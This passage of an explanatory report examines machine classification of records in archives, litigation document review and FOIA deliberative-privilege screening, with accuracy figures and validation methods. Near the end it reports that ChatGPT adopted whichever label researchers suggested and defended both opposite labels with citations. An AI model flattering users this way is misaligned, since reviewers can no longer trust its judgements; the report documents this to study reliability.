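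The Virginia method improves accuracy because the archivist and the software tend to make different mistakes. The study is therefore better evidence for pairing a labeller with an independent reviewer than for letting the labeller check its own work.

### New Zealand's 2022 trial with ten classes

Christman had two options at each stage, but public bodies in New Zealand have far more, with thousands of classes and subclasses across government, according to Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud* (2024). From February to July 2022, the national archives ran a proof of concept to test whether machine learning could identify the right class for a record.

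The Ministry for Primary Industries provided about 1,400 records from the late 1990s on preparations for the Y2K computer bug, which its officials had already classified by hand. The Ministry of Justice, which had recently tested automatic classification on its own shared drives, contributed staff and experience. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each built a system for free, Microsoft through its partner Insight. Both companies sell the services they used, and the accuracy figures come from the suppliers' own reports.

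Amazon's system is the better documented of the two. *Document Understanding Proof of Concept* (Hind, 2022) reports that the system was trained on 956 records and tested on 318, and chose the correct class 88% of the time. Two of the ten classes held 71% of the records, while five had 30 or fewer each.

| Class | Records in the collection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | 491 | 106 of 112 test records correct |
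| 4.1.1 | 114 | Good |
| 1.3.2 | 30 | Poor |
| 1.2.1 | 20 | Poor |
| 8.1.1 | 7 | Four records to learn from and one to test |

The system's recall was only 0.78. When each record has exactly one class, recall over all the records equals accuracy, so this lower figure is presumably an average that gives each class equal weight. The two measures can differ much more. A system that got the two biggest classes right and everything else wrong would have 71% accuracy on this collection but an average recall of 20%.

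Neither measure accounts for what happens to a misclassified record. Confusing two classes does no harm if they have the same retention period and final outcome, but the mistake is permanent if one class leads to the archives and the other to destruction. Hind does not separate these two kinds of error. Archives New Zealand had not set a minimum accuracy for the trial and concluded that it would need to discuss one, especially if software were to dispose of records automatically.

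The classifier never received 114 of the 1,391 files because the supplier could not convert them, owing to old formats, corruption, passwords or unexplained errors. If these count as failures and the 88% accuracy holds for the rest, the system would correctly handle about 81% of the collection. AI chats are mostly plain text and should have fewer conversion failures, at least while the platform that holds them is still in use.

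The Microsoft trial shows how much these systems depend on examples. *Outcome Document* (Malloch and van Heerden, 2022) reports 35–40% accuracy after training on 100 files and 75–85% after training on 1,400, though Archives New Zealand's figures differ slightly. Few public bodies are likely to have 1,000 AI chats that a records officer has already classified. All the training files came from one ministry's work on one project, so the system would probably do worse on records about something else. Staff also did several steps by hand, including copying the documents into the system and entering its classifications in the catalogue.

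An older Australian test used a larger collection and had similar difficulties. NSW State Archives' *Case Study* describes a pilot on New South Wales government files in which one class dominated and results varied considerably between classes. Even in a run on 25,568 files that included only classes with at least 200 files each, precision and recall were only about 0.7 to 0.8.

### Sensitivity labels in the New Zealand trial

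The trial was also supposed to produce accurate security labels, but Amazon's team could not train a model for this because the ministry's data contained no such labels. Hind thinks a model could do the task with suitable examples, but he expects these to be hard to obtain because it would have to be trained on restricted documents. He advises extracting the security markings that documents already carry. Microsoft's system could extract labels that staff had entered, but for the demonstration staff had added them by hand to documents that were not sensitive.

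Amazon's software flagged about 89,000 possible instances of personal information in 1,277 documents, or about 70 per document. Many were names and dates, and few of the dates were likely to be dates of birth. Others were rows of spreadsheet figures that looked like bank account or credit card numbers. A rule that restricted every flagged document could easily have restricted most of the collection.

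In another part of the trial, Archives New Zealand wanted to find records of interest to Māori, and Amazon trained a model to recognise the names of iwi, or tribes. The model had 99% precision and 100% recall in training, but the training labels had come from a program that searched the text for names on a list, so these scores mostly measured how well the model could reproduce the list. When the team checked the results for 57 other documents by hand, 36% of the iwi flags were wrong.

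Even with a high score, the archives would still have had to decide what counts as "of interest". One document used the word *tikanga*, a Māori term for customary practice, more than 500 times. Hind asks whether such words are too generic to be useful, and recommends that the archives first define more clearly what they are looking for.

### Why the software did not replace manual sorting

Archives New Zealand concluded that the technology was promising but that the disposal rules also needed revising. Some disposal authorities cannot be automated because the events that start or end a retention period were defined with human decision-makers and paper files in mind. Archives New Zealand proposed continuing with the general disposal authorities, which cover common functions such as finance and human resources. These are a sensible place to start, since many agencies could share the same training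 examples.

Hind notes that the software classified 1,277 records in ten minutes, but that the trial neither proved nor disproved that it would reduce human work. As an example of the checks that would remain, he suggests having a person review every label with less than 95% confidence. The savings would largely depend on how many records fell below such a threshold. Agencies were still relying on manual processes in 2023/24, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *NZ government agencies urged to adopt AI to fix records gap*.

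### A language model at Te Papa

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, later tried a general-purpose language model, which does not need thousands of labelled examples. *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, 2026) describes how the museum tested whether AI could help appraise 32,000 records of its own work, dating back to 1865. Most are on paper, so the model read catalogue entries instead of the records. Many staff had written these entries over the years, each using their own vocabulary.

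The museum first tried matching words in the catalogue with words in its disposal authorities. This failed because the two had few words in common, and some of those had different meanings. For instance, a "donation" could be money or an object for the collection.

The museum then gave the disposal authorities to a model on an OpenAI platform and prompted it to act as a "strict appraiser". The model had to return a class, a confidence level and its reasoning for each catalogue entry. At first it confidently returned classes that did not exist and mixed up the definitions of others. Watkins and Twist concluded that it could not interpret the nested file containing the classes, and a flat table worked much better.

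Several other changes raised the success rate to about 75%:

- The museum made its instructions clearer.
- It limited the catalogue data so that general descriptions did not drown out details of the individual record.
- A script scanned each entry for keywords and added a hint, which made some use of the word matching that had failed on its own.
- The script also checked that the chosen class existed, and asked the model to try again if it did not.

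This last check is simple and effective against invented classes, but it cannot detect a real class that is wrong for the record.

The museum processed 1,000 records in 3.5 hours for about NZ$12. At that rate, all 32,000 would take 112 hours and cost less than NZ$400. However, Watkins and Twist told a reader that checking the output took considerable time. If staff spent two minutes on each record, checking the whole collection would take more than 1,000 hours.

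Te Papa's 75% is not comparable with the 88% in the Amazon trial. Amazon's system had to choose the same class as the ministry's officials, while Te Papa's only had to choose one that a human appraiser could reasonably have chosen from the available information. Many of Te Papa's failures were also "technically defensible on paper" but did not fit the museum's wider circumstances. The reader also asked whether the failures tended to keep too much or discard too much, which an archive would most need to know, but the reply gives no breakdown.

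One example shows why the museum decided not to proceed. Te Papa would keep a record that the model classed as "Research", but one classed as "Records of Agency History/Social Development" would go to the national archives. The descriptions of two such records could look much the same, but the choice affects which researchers and institutions can easily use them. Watkins and Twist concluded that a curator had to weigh these consequences, partly because the museum is investigating the origins of its collections, which can make an apparently routine record valuable.

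The model may have performed poorly partly because the museum, after a discussion of cultural and privacy concerns, had left out the catalogue's notes on provenance and on associated people and places. Some of those notes might have shown why a record mattered. The museum also found that many catalogue descriptions were broad enough to fit more than one class, and now considers it more useful to improve the descriptions before trying AI again. Newer models would probably invent fewer classes, but they would still have to guess at facts they weren't given.

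### Few tests of language models on retention classes

Te Papa's experiment appears to be the only published test from 2025 or 2026 of a language model on a public body's actual retention classes. Research reviews do not supply others. *Tracing the Past, Predicting the Future* (Shinde, Kirstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 45 papers on AI in archives, none later than 2023. *AI in Archival Science*, a 2024 review, found five papers on appraisal, which it defines as identifying material valuable enough for an archive to acquire.

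Experts still recommend the technology. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a British study that drew on interviews, lists appraisal and selection among the tasks where AI could bring clear benefits. In it, John Sheridan of the UK National Archives describes a series of sieves, with simple tools first, then language models, and finally expert review of the most valuable material. As in the Virginia method, software decides what experts look at. The main risk is also similar, because the experts never see what the earlier sieves removed.

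The closest earlier test of a language model is in *ArcGPT* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which trained a fairly small model on archival material and tested it on 250 scanned Chinese administrative records. Archival science students had labelled the retention periods. The model had 93% precision and 80% recall. These figures are consistent with a choice between two categories, which is much easier than a choice among ten. If so, the model found 123 of the 153 records in one category and wrongly assigned nine others to it.

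An older type of model, BERT, had 95% recall but only 72% precision on the same records. BERT would be safer if records in the category are kept permanently, and ArcGPT would be safer if they are destroyed early.

AI outputs may be easier to classify than Te Papa's records in one respect, because the conversation often shows their purpose. In one example from the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, an AI tool takes notes at a staff meeting, an employee reviews and edits them, and the notes count as staff meeting minutes. NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* advises agencies to record the software and prompts used to generate a record, which would give a separate labeller some of the same information. Nobody appears to have measured how much this information improves the choice of retention class. Measuring it would require AI conversations that records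 staff had already classified, preferably twice.

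## AI review in litigation: the Redgrave study and Schulte v. LinkedIn

Te Papa's model sorted 1,000 catalogue entries. Litigation offers much larger tests of language models, because a party to a big lawsuit may have to sort hundreds of thousands of documents. The other side also has good reason to look for mistakes. The label is simpler than a retention class, since a document is either responsive or not. As in the archive trials, the AI labels documents that other people wrote.

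### From keywords to prompts

Lawyers used to search electronic files mainly with keywords. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced legal staff who knew the documents well believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, puts the real figure at about 20%. (Three of its five authors work at Relativity, which makes the review software discussed below.) The searchers could not easily notice the problem because they never saw the documents their keywords had missed.

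Technology-assisted review uses software that learns from human decisions. In its older form, called simple learning or TAR 1, lawyers label a training set and the software learns which features of the language go with each label. The lawyers also label a control set, which they keep out of the training, and compare the software's predictions with their own labels. They add training documents until the predictions are good enough. The software then scores the whole collection, and the lawyers read only the documents with high scores.

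Continuous learning, or TAR 2, has no separate training stage. The software re-ranks the unread documents while the reviewers work, as it did in the Virginia study of Governor Kaine's emails.

A language model can classify documents without first learning from labelled examples. A lawyer writes a prompt that describes what counts as responsive, much like instructions for junior reviewers. The model applies the prompt to each document and returns a label, an explanation and quotations from the text. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend refining the prompt on a small sample, then testing it on about 1,000 random documents that people have labelled independently, before running it on everything. Whoever writes the prompt should not see the test documents. A new prompt, an updated model or a different mix of documents may require a new test.

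Human error enters the two approaches at different points. Trained software learns from many separate human decisions, including careless ones. If the person writing a prompt misreads the request, that one mistake can affect every document. Prompts suit records work in one respect, because a retention schedule already consists of written definitions.

### A test on 45,004 opioid documents

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and three co-authors published a comparison of the two approaches for the law firm Redgrave LLP. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the drug maker Mallinckrodt's files. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's blog, that an email was not responsive just because it was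 about opioid sales.

One workflow used aiR for Review, Relativity's language-model tool. The other was a managed review, in which 24 people read documents in an order set by Relativity's older continuous-learning software. Cimplifi, the company that ran the managed review, says in its post *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents blind and judged 73 of them responsive.

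| | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 77.9–94.2% | 52.3–75.3% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.8–35.0% | 30.4–48.4% |
| Responsive documents found in the sample | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Documents flagged in the sample | 224 | 120 |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. The two recall intervals do not overlap, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The intervals are wide because the expert judged only 73 documents responsive, so each one changes recall by 1.4 points. They also do not account for mistakes by the expert.

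The hours cover different work, because nobody read the documents that aiR flagged, whereas contract lawyers had read everything that the managed review marked responsive. In the full collection, aiR would have flagged about 10,000 documents, of which roughly 7,000 were not responsive by the expert's standard. Reading all 10,000 at the managed review's pace would take about 250 to 330 hours, which is still a large saving but well short of the 98% that Keeling reports. He acknowledges the lower precision and argues that flagging more documents is often worth the extra reading when a lot is at stake.

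The expert later reviewed again the 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had flagged, this time with aiR's explanations, and changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents (12%) on his first pass. That is about the same share that aiR missed when measured against the expert's answers.

Keeling sees the ten changes as a benefit of pairing an expert with AI. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the explanations had corrected the first expert or merely persuaded him. The researchers also never tested whether similar arguments could have persuaded him to reject documents he had accepted. An organisation whose staff check an AI system's labels can reduce this problem by showing them the explanation only after they have recorded their own answer.

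### Comparing the methods on the same task

Redgrave shared its data, and *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) argues that the two headline recall figures are not comparable, mainly because the workflows did different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software put it in the queue and a contract lawyer then judged it responsive, so every wrong rejection by a lawyer lowered recall. For aiR, the model's label was final.

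The contract lawyers and the expert also disagreed about what was responsive. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. Their overlap was 32%, within the 16% to 35% range that Cormack and Grossman cite for pairs of professional reviewers. Whoever wrote aiR's prompts may have understood the request more as the expert did. If so, part of the gap reflects that shared understanding rather than the technology.

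The cut-offs differed too. The aiR tool grades documents, and its recall is 88% when documents graded "marginal" and those that returned an error are also counted as responsive. Counting only documents graded "responsive" or "highly responsive" gives higher precision but lower recall.

To put the methods on an equal footing, Cormack and Grossman calculated recall for both tools with the same party making the final decision.

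| Who has the final say | Recall with the older software | Recall with aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

aiR's advantage disappears when the lawyers decide. The lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents the expert wanted, so no tool could have achieved recall much above 65% when they made the decisions.

The second row makes the older software look better than it is. Its 97.2% recall appears to come from accepting all 34,409 documents that the software had given the lawyers to review, which is 76% of the collection. Picking 76% of the documents at random would have given 76% recall, while aiR reached 88% by flagging only about 22%. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using the older software this way would probably be disproportionate because of the cost.

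S-CAL, a method that Cormack and Grossman published in 2016, is a better comparison for an organisation that wants software to decide. It learns from a fixed sample of documents, here 2,000 that the contract lawyers had labelled, and then ranks the rest without further human help. Its results roughly matched aiR's at both aiR cut-offs. Labelling 2,000 documents at the managed review's pace would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for the aiR workflow. But once the documents have been converted into a suitable form, S-CAL can be trained and run on 1.4 million of them in about eight seconds on ordinary computers. Relativity declined to tell the researchers what extra usage of aiR would cost.

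One result does favour the language model. On the strict reading, aiR's overlap with the expert was 42%, compared with 36% for S-CAL and 32% for the contract lawyers. The sample had so few responsive documents that some of that difference could be chance. Counting the marginal documents as well reduced aiR's overlap to 28%, the lowest of the four.

The Redgrave team does not appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. Its June working paper had already accepted part of the argument, stating that the 64% reflected the reviewers and the quality checks as well as the algorithm. A more modest finding than the headline survives the dispute. Given only written instructions, a language model applied a difficult legal definition about as well as software trained on 2,000 human decisions.

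Even this result may not carry over to other collections. It comes from one legal matter, one review team and one set of prompts, and Redgrave has kept the prompts confidential. The opioid litigation also received extensive press coverage, so a language model may have learned about it in training. It would not have that advantage with an organisation's internal chats.

Precision would also change with the share of documents that are responsive. The aiR tool wrongly flagged about 17% of the non-responsive documents in the sample. With the same error rates, its precision would be 56% in a collection where 20% of the documents were responsive, but only 5% where 1% were. Keeling attributes aiR's low precision partly to the rarity of responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman reply that in a 2009 evaluation, older methods achieved 67% to 88% precision on topics where no more than 1.5% of the emails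 were relevant. A classifier can be that precise when relevant documents are rare if it wrongly flags very few of the others.

### A quality check that reported 100% recall

The managed review's own quality check did not reveal the contract lawyers' mistakes. It was an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents that the software had set aside unread. None of the sampled documents were responsive, so the tool reported 100% recall. The expert estimated recall at 64% from a sample of the whole collection.

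ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes Redgrave's explanation of why both figures were accurate for what they measured. An elusion sample can reveal only the responsive documents that nobody read. If a lawyer reads a responsive document and rejects it, it is left out of the production but never enters the pile being sampled. The figures in the reanalysis imply that this happened to about 24 of the 26 responsive documents that the managed review missed in the expert's sample. The software also learned from each wrong rejection as though it were correct.

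This error can be large in other cases too. The ACEDS article cites a 2024 study of a real review in which elusion sampling estimated recall at 94% and 91%, while a fuller sample estimated it at 65% and 55%. The remedy is to sample the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected as well as those they never read. Federal courts ordered this in litigation over insulin prices and over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, after defendants proposed to check only the unread documents. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

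Whoever grades the sample also needs to be independent of the review. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that in litigation the same decisions are often used to help train the system, determine when it stops and grade it.

### How much a low elusion rate leaves behind

An organisation that plans to delete whatever its labeller discards will want to know how many discarded items to check. If a share *p* of them should have been kept, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of these is

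(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the organisation needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. For small values of *p* this works out at about *n* = 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The earlier figure of 0.23% for a clean sample of 1,600 is slightly higher than the rule gives because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

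Suppose a labeller has sorted a government department's chats. It correctly marked 10,000 to keep and marked 1,000,000 for deletion. Staff check a random sample of the chats marked for deletion and find no mistakes.

| Chats sampled, with no mistakes found | Elusion rate is probably below | Chats that could still be wrongly deleted | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 | 33% |
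| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

The department could still be about to delete half of everything it should keep, even if a sample of 300 chats puts the elusion rate below 1%. A single mistake in that sample would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To bring the limit back to 1%, the department would have to check roughly 475 chats in total and find no more than that one mistake.

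Even a large sample can leave recall uncertain when the category is rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are responsive. Reviewers check 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten responsive ones. The best estimates are 0.67% for elusion and 67% for recall, but the true recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%.

Measuring recall to within five percentage points requires a sample containing about 385 responsive documents. Since 7.3% of the Redgrave collection was responsive, the expert would have had to read about 5,300 documents to find that many, instead of 1,000. If only 2% of an organisation's chats were worth keeping, staff would have to read more than 19,000.

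### LinkedIn's review and its undisclosed error rates

A producing party that calculates these figures may not have to show them to its opponent. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn had to search 19 employees' files for documents the plaintiffs had requested. On 15 May 2026 it gave the plaintiffs the 25 search strings it would use to narrow the files, and told them that aiR would help filter out non-responsive documents from those that remained.

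When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each label category, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. The collection aiR was to label contained 204,444 documents.

The plaintiffs then asked the court to forbid the search strings, to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the labels. Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order signed on 30 June.

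She found that the plaintiffs had not shown the search strings to be too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have been a substantial burden. She still told the two sides to discuss the strings.

She refused the error metrics for two reasons, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). First, the rules already in force for the case required a party only to disclose that it intended to use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had disclosed this. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", in which one side investigates how the other conducted its search. A party that wants it must point to a "specific deficiency" in what it has received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the collection.

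Andrew Peck, the retired judge who first approved technology-assisted review in 2012, and his colleague Reema Holz describe the order as the first federal ruling to accept the use of generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But the plaintiffs had not challenged that part of the plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether aiR was accurate enough. Her order does not bind other courts and is not evidence of how well the tool performed.

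Only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery notes, so under the order the plaintiffs must find evidence that documents are missing before they can see the figures that might show this. They can look for gaps by comparing what they receive with other sources, such as messages a third party has kept. But someone who asks a public body for its officials' AI chats will rarely have a second copy to compare.

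### Uber's 300 rejected documents

Two days later, another judge in the same district took a different approach in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, in which the FTC accuses the company of enrolling customers in its paid subscription service without their consent. Uber was using technology-assisted review with human-labelled training documents, and its responsiveness rate had stayed at about 10%. Uber attributed this to its broad search terms, but the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were defining "responsive" too narrowly.

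Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial training set, excluding privileged ones. The sample could show whether Uber was training its software badly, and Hixson wrote that there is "no real way to answer that question without data", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). If Uber was, the court could order it to retrain the software.

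Uber objected that its choice of training documents would reveal its lawyers' thinking, which the law protects as work product. Hixson answered that the responsive documents would reveal it just as much, so by that reasoning no party should ever have to produce documents after reviewing them. He refused the FTC's other request, to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was only 11 days away.

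The two orders can be reconciled. LinkedIn had complied with existing disclosure rules, whereas Hixson observed that Uber and the FTC had no arrangement for exchanging training sets. The FTC also had a specific theory of what had gone wrong and asked for documents that could test it. The history of the case may have helped the FTC too, since in March the court had ordered Uber to produce internal documents after the FTC complained of receiving only 72 (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*).

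If the FTC finds no mistakes in the sample of 300 documents, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1% of the rejected training documents were misclassified. That would show that the reviewers' initial standard was sound, but not how many responsive documents the software later missed.

Hixson's remedy also would not work in the same form against LinkedIn, which had no training set to sample. The closest equivalent is the prompt. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have not settled whether a party must disclose its prompts or the AI's written explanations, and it advises lawyers to treat prompts as work product. A random sample of the documents the AI rejected would avoid that question and test the labels more directly.

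Parties can also agree on disclosure in advance. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed to share prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates, as described in Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026). A public body could make a similar commitment before it lets software label its records, because negotiating one would be harder once a requester suspects that something is missing.

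### Language models and attorney-client privilege

Before handing over responsive documents, lawyers remove those covered by attorney-client privilege, which broadly protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Privilege is the closest equivalent in litigation to an exemption under a freedom of information law, because the label determines what the other side may see. Lawyers have been slower to trust software to find privileged documents than responsive ones, partly because older forms of technology-assisted review were less effective at finding the privileged ones.

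Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes how one of the law firm's attorneys used aiR for Privilege, another Relativity tool, on about 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. The tool needs no prompt, but it needs a list of the lawyers, law firms and outside parties named in the documents, marked to show whether each is on the client's side. An email copied to a consultant, for example, might be privileged if the consultant was helping the client's lawyers, but not if the consultant worked for an opponent. Compiling the list took one attorney nearly two weeks.

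The tool then assigned the documents to categories. Some were clear, but others needed much more human reading:

- emails to or from a lawyer in which nobody appears to ask for or give legal advice
- documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer
- borderline documents, whose status the tool found unclear.

Emails in the first group need particular care because employees can copy in a lawyer just to make a message look privileged. The attorney found the categories very useful for deciding what people should read next but made little use of the AI's written explanations.

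Relativity designed the tool to favour recall over precision, so that it would miss as few privileged documents as possible. In freedom of information work, a tool designed this way would tend to withhold too much rather than release too much, and people would have to correct the excess. Even after paying for human checks, Arnold & Porter spent about 75% less than it estimated for a full human review. The firm gives no recall, precision or error rate for the tool, so its account is evidence of savings in one case but not of accurate labelling.

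In January 2026, LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted that generative AI would become integral to privilege screening that year but not substantially replace traditional review for responsiveness. By May, LinkedIn had let a language model make the final decisions on responsiveness, while an Arnold & Porter attorney still considered human review necessary for privilege. That caution makes sense because wrongly releasing a privileged document is hard to undo.

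A chat assistant that labelled its own outputs for privilege would need the same background information that aiR for Privilege needs. The conversation might show that an employee wanted help with a letter to "Sam", but not that Sam was the company's lawyer or that the employee later forwarded the letter to someone outside the company. Disclosure to an outsider can end the privilege, so a privilege label, like a retention class, can go out of date.

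## Finding deliberative text under Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act

Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold lawyers' advice, the kind of text that Arnold & Porter's tool searched for. Under the deliberative process privilege, it also lets them withhold the opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, which are harder to recognise. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Deliberative Process Privilege*, the privilege is meant to encourage frank discussion of policy, prevent the disclosure of proposals before an agency adopts them, and avoid confusing the public. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether software can find passages covered by the privilege, each time using papers from Bill Clinton's White House.

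### The two-part test

The deliberative process privilege covers a passage only if it is predecisional (written before the agency settled the matter) and deliberative (part of the give and take of reaching a decision, as a recommendation or an opinion is). The document must also have stayed inside the executive branch. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 5* quotes the statutory text, under which the privilege does not apply to records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them.

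Suppose a memo at a federal housing agency reads: "Last winter, 212 tenants reported damp. I think we should repair their homes first. The Secretary approved the repair budget in March." The first sentence states a fact and the third reports a decision. Only the second is likely to be deliberative. The law requires the agency to release any part of the memo that it can reasonably separate from the exempt text, so it can't withhold the whole memo because of that one sentence.

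The line between fact and opinion is not always clear. An agency may be able to withhold facts if choosing them took judgement, and comments on a draft can be purely factual. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on documents about a ruse in which the FBI used the names of media organisations. It upheld the government's refusal to release some of the documents, including emails in which FBI leaders deliberated. But it held that comments on the accuracy of factual statements in a draft report were not deliberative, because checking facts did not call for judgement.

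Much of what a reviewer needs to know is outside the document. If the housing memo's writer had copied in a tenants' association, it would no longer be internal. If the Secretary had already chosen which homes to repair first, the second sentence might be a comment on a settled policy. Even then, it could count as predecisional if it discussed a recommendation that the agency never expressly adopted. The roles of the people named can also help a court decide, according to *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC* (2025), the Department of Justice's summary of a ruling from September of that year.

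Since 2016 an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing the text, so it can still have to release a passage that meets both parts of the test. Whether release would do harm may depend on current events or on how sensitive the policy still is, and neither will appear in the memo.

### Two lawyers and 447 paragraphs

Agencies rarely publish text that they have withheld, so researchers lacked examples to share. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) instead uses papers in the Clinton presidential library from the files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, two lawyers on Clinton's Domestic Policy Council. A similar restriction can keep advice to a president closed for up to 12 years, after which Exemption 5 no longer applies to it.

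Jason Baron, a specialist in freedom of information law, labelled about 2,700 paragraphs. He simplified the task by treating every document as a draft and ignoring the question of foreseeable harm. He also left most plainly non-exempt documents, such as newspaper articles, out of the main collection.

A second lawyer independently labelled 447 of the paragraphs. Baron had marked 166 of them exempt, the second lawyer marked 229, and they agreed on 160. Those 160 are 68% of the paragraphs that at least one of them marked exempt, about twice the overlap between the contract lawyers and the expert in the Redgrave study. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials' public appearances, and courts have disagreed about whether the privilege covers those. When the two lawyers discussed their differences, Baron changed 58 of his labels to exempt and two to non-exempt. Under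 his original labels, he would have released about a quarter of the paragraphs he later agreed were exempt.

Baron and colleagues then trained several older types of classifier on the labels. They scored them with F1, a single figure that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best classifiers scored 70% to 83% when trained and tested on one person's files, labelled by one reviewer. On Rice's files, the best score was 71%, but it fell to 57% when the classifiers were trained on Kagan's files instead, even though Baron had labelled both sets. Marking every paragraph exempt would have scored 39%.

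Some of the success came from easy paragraphs, such as email headers and signature blocks. The researchers removed these and repeated one test for each kind of mismatch between the training and test documents. No trained classifier then beat marking everything exempt. An agency that bought a classifier trained on another office's files could easily get one that does no better.

Keyword search did even worse. Baron's list of keywords, which included "recommendation", "candid" and "frank", matched only about a third of the exempt paragraphs. Of the 20 words that counted most towards an exempt label in one trained classifier, only "option" was also on his list.

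### ChatGPT agrees with a wrong label

In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (2023), Baron, Rollings and Oard replaced the trained classifier with ChatGPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. They asked it about 1,719 paragraphs one at a time, leaving out the trivial ones, and tried five wordings of the question.

The model's best F1 was 0.584, or 0.610 if "unsure" answers counted as non-exempt. A trained classifier had reached 0.704 on the same collection, and marking everything exempt would have scored 0.620. This was an early model, so its scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

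When the researchers added details about the document, such as a memo's sender, recipient, date and subject, recall rose from 0.441 to 0.605 and precision from 0.498 to 0.541. These details can show whether a paragraph comes from an internal document, which is often unclear from the paragraph alone. A labeller inside a chat assistant might have an advantage because it could have information about the user's agency and current work.

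The researchers also found that ChatGPT accepted the wrong label in most of the examples where they supplied one, though in a few it reached its own conclusion. In one example, they showed it two options from a memo on compensation for uranium miners with lung cancer, both of them deliberative. Without a hint, ChatGPT classed one as exempt and called the other a final decision. When told that both were deliberative, it explained why they were, and when told that both were factual, it defended that too, citing court cases.

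An official who calls a chat "just brainstorming" suggests a label in the same way. An agency could guard against this by giving the labeller a short list of facts, such as who received the text and whether the decision is final, instead of the conversation.

The explanations were fairly good by the standards of the field. Baron and colleagues compared them with letters that three agencies had sent Baron to justify withholding records. One letter was more thorough than ChatGPT's explanations, one was about as good, and one did little more than cite the statute. But a reviewer has little reason to trust a justification from a model that can justify either label equally well.

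### From paragraphs to sentences

*Improving Automated Detection of FOIA Deliberative Process Privilege Content* (Giannella, Branting and colleagues, 2024) kept the paragraph labels but gave the older classifiers more complex information about language than word counts. This made them significantly more accurate, and BERT, a type of language model also used in the Chinese archival test, was more accurate still.

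A team led by Karl Branting then relabelled the papers sentence by sentence, marking a sentence "always deliberative" if a reader could tell that it was deliberative from the sentence alone. The label applies to "You could also announce that you will expand AmeriCorps" (the national service programme), but not to a sentence reporting that up to 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly.

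Labelling passages without their context makes the task clearer for software, but a reviewer would use that context. Under a heading such as "Options for the Secretary", "A two-year pilot in three cities" might well be deliberative. Without the heading, it looks like a description. High scores on these labels would therefore show that a model can recognise the language of advice, which is only part of deciding whether the privilege applies.

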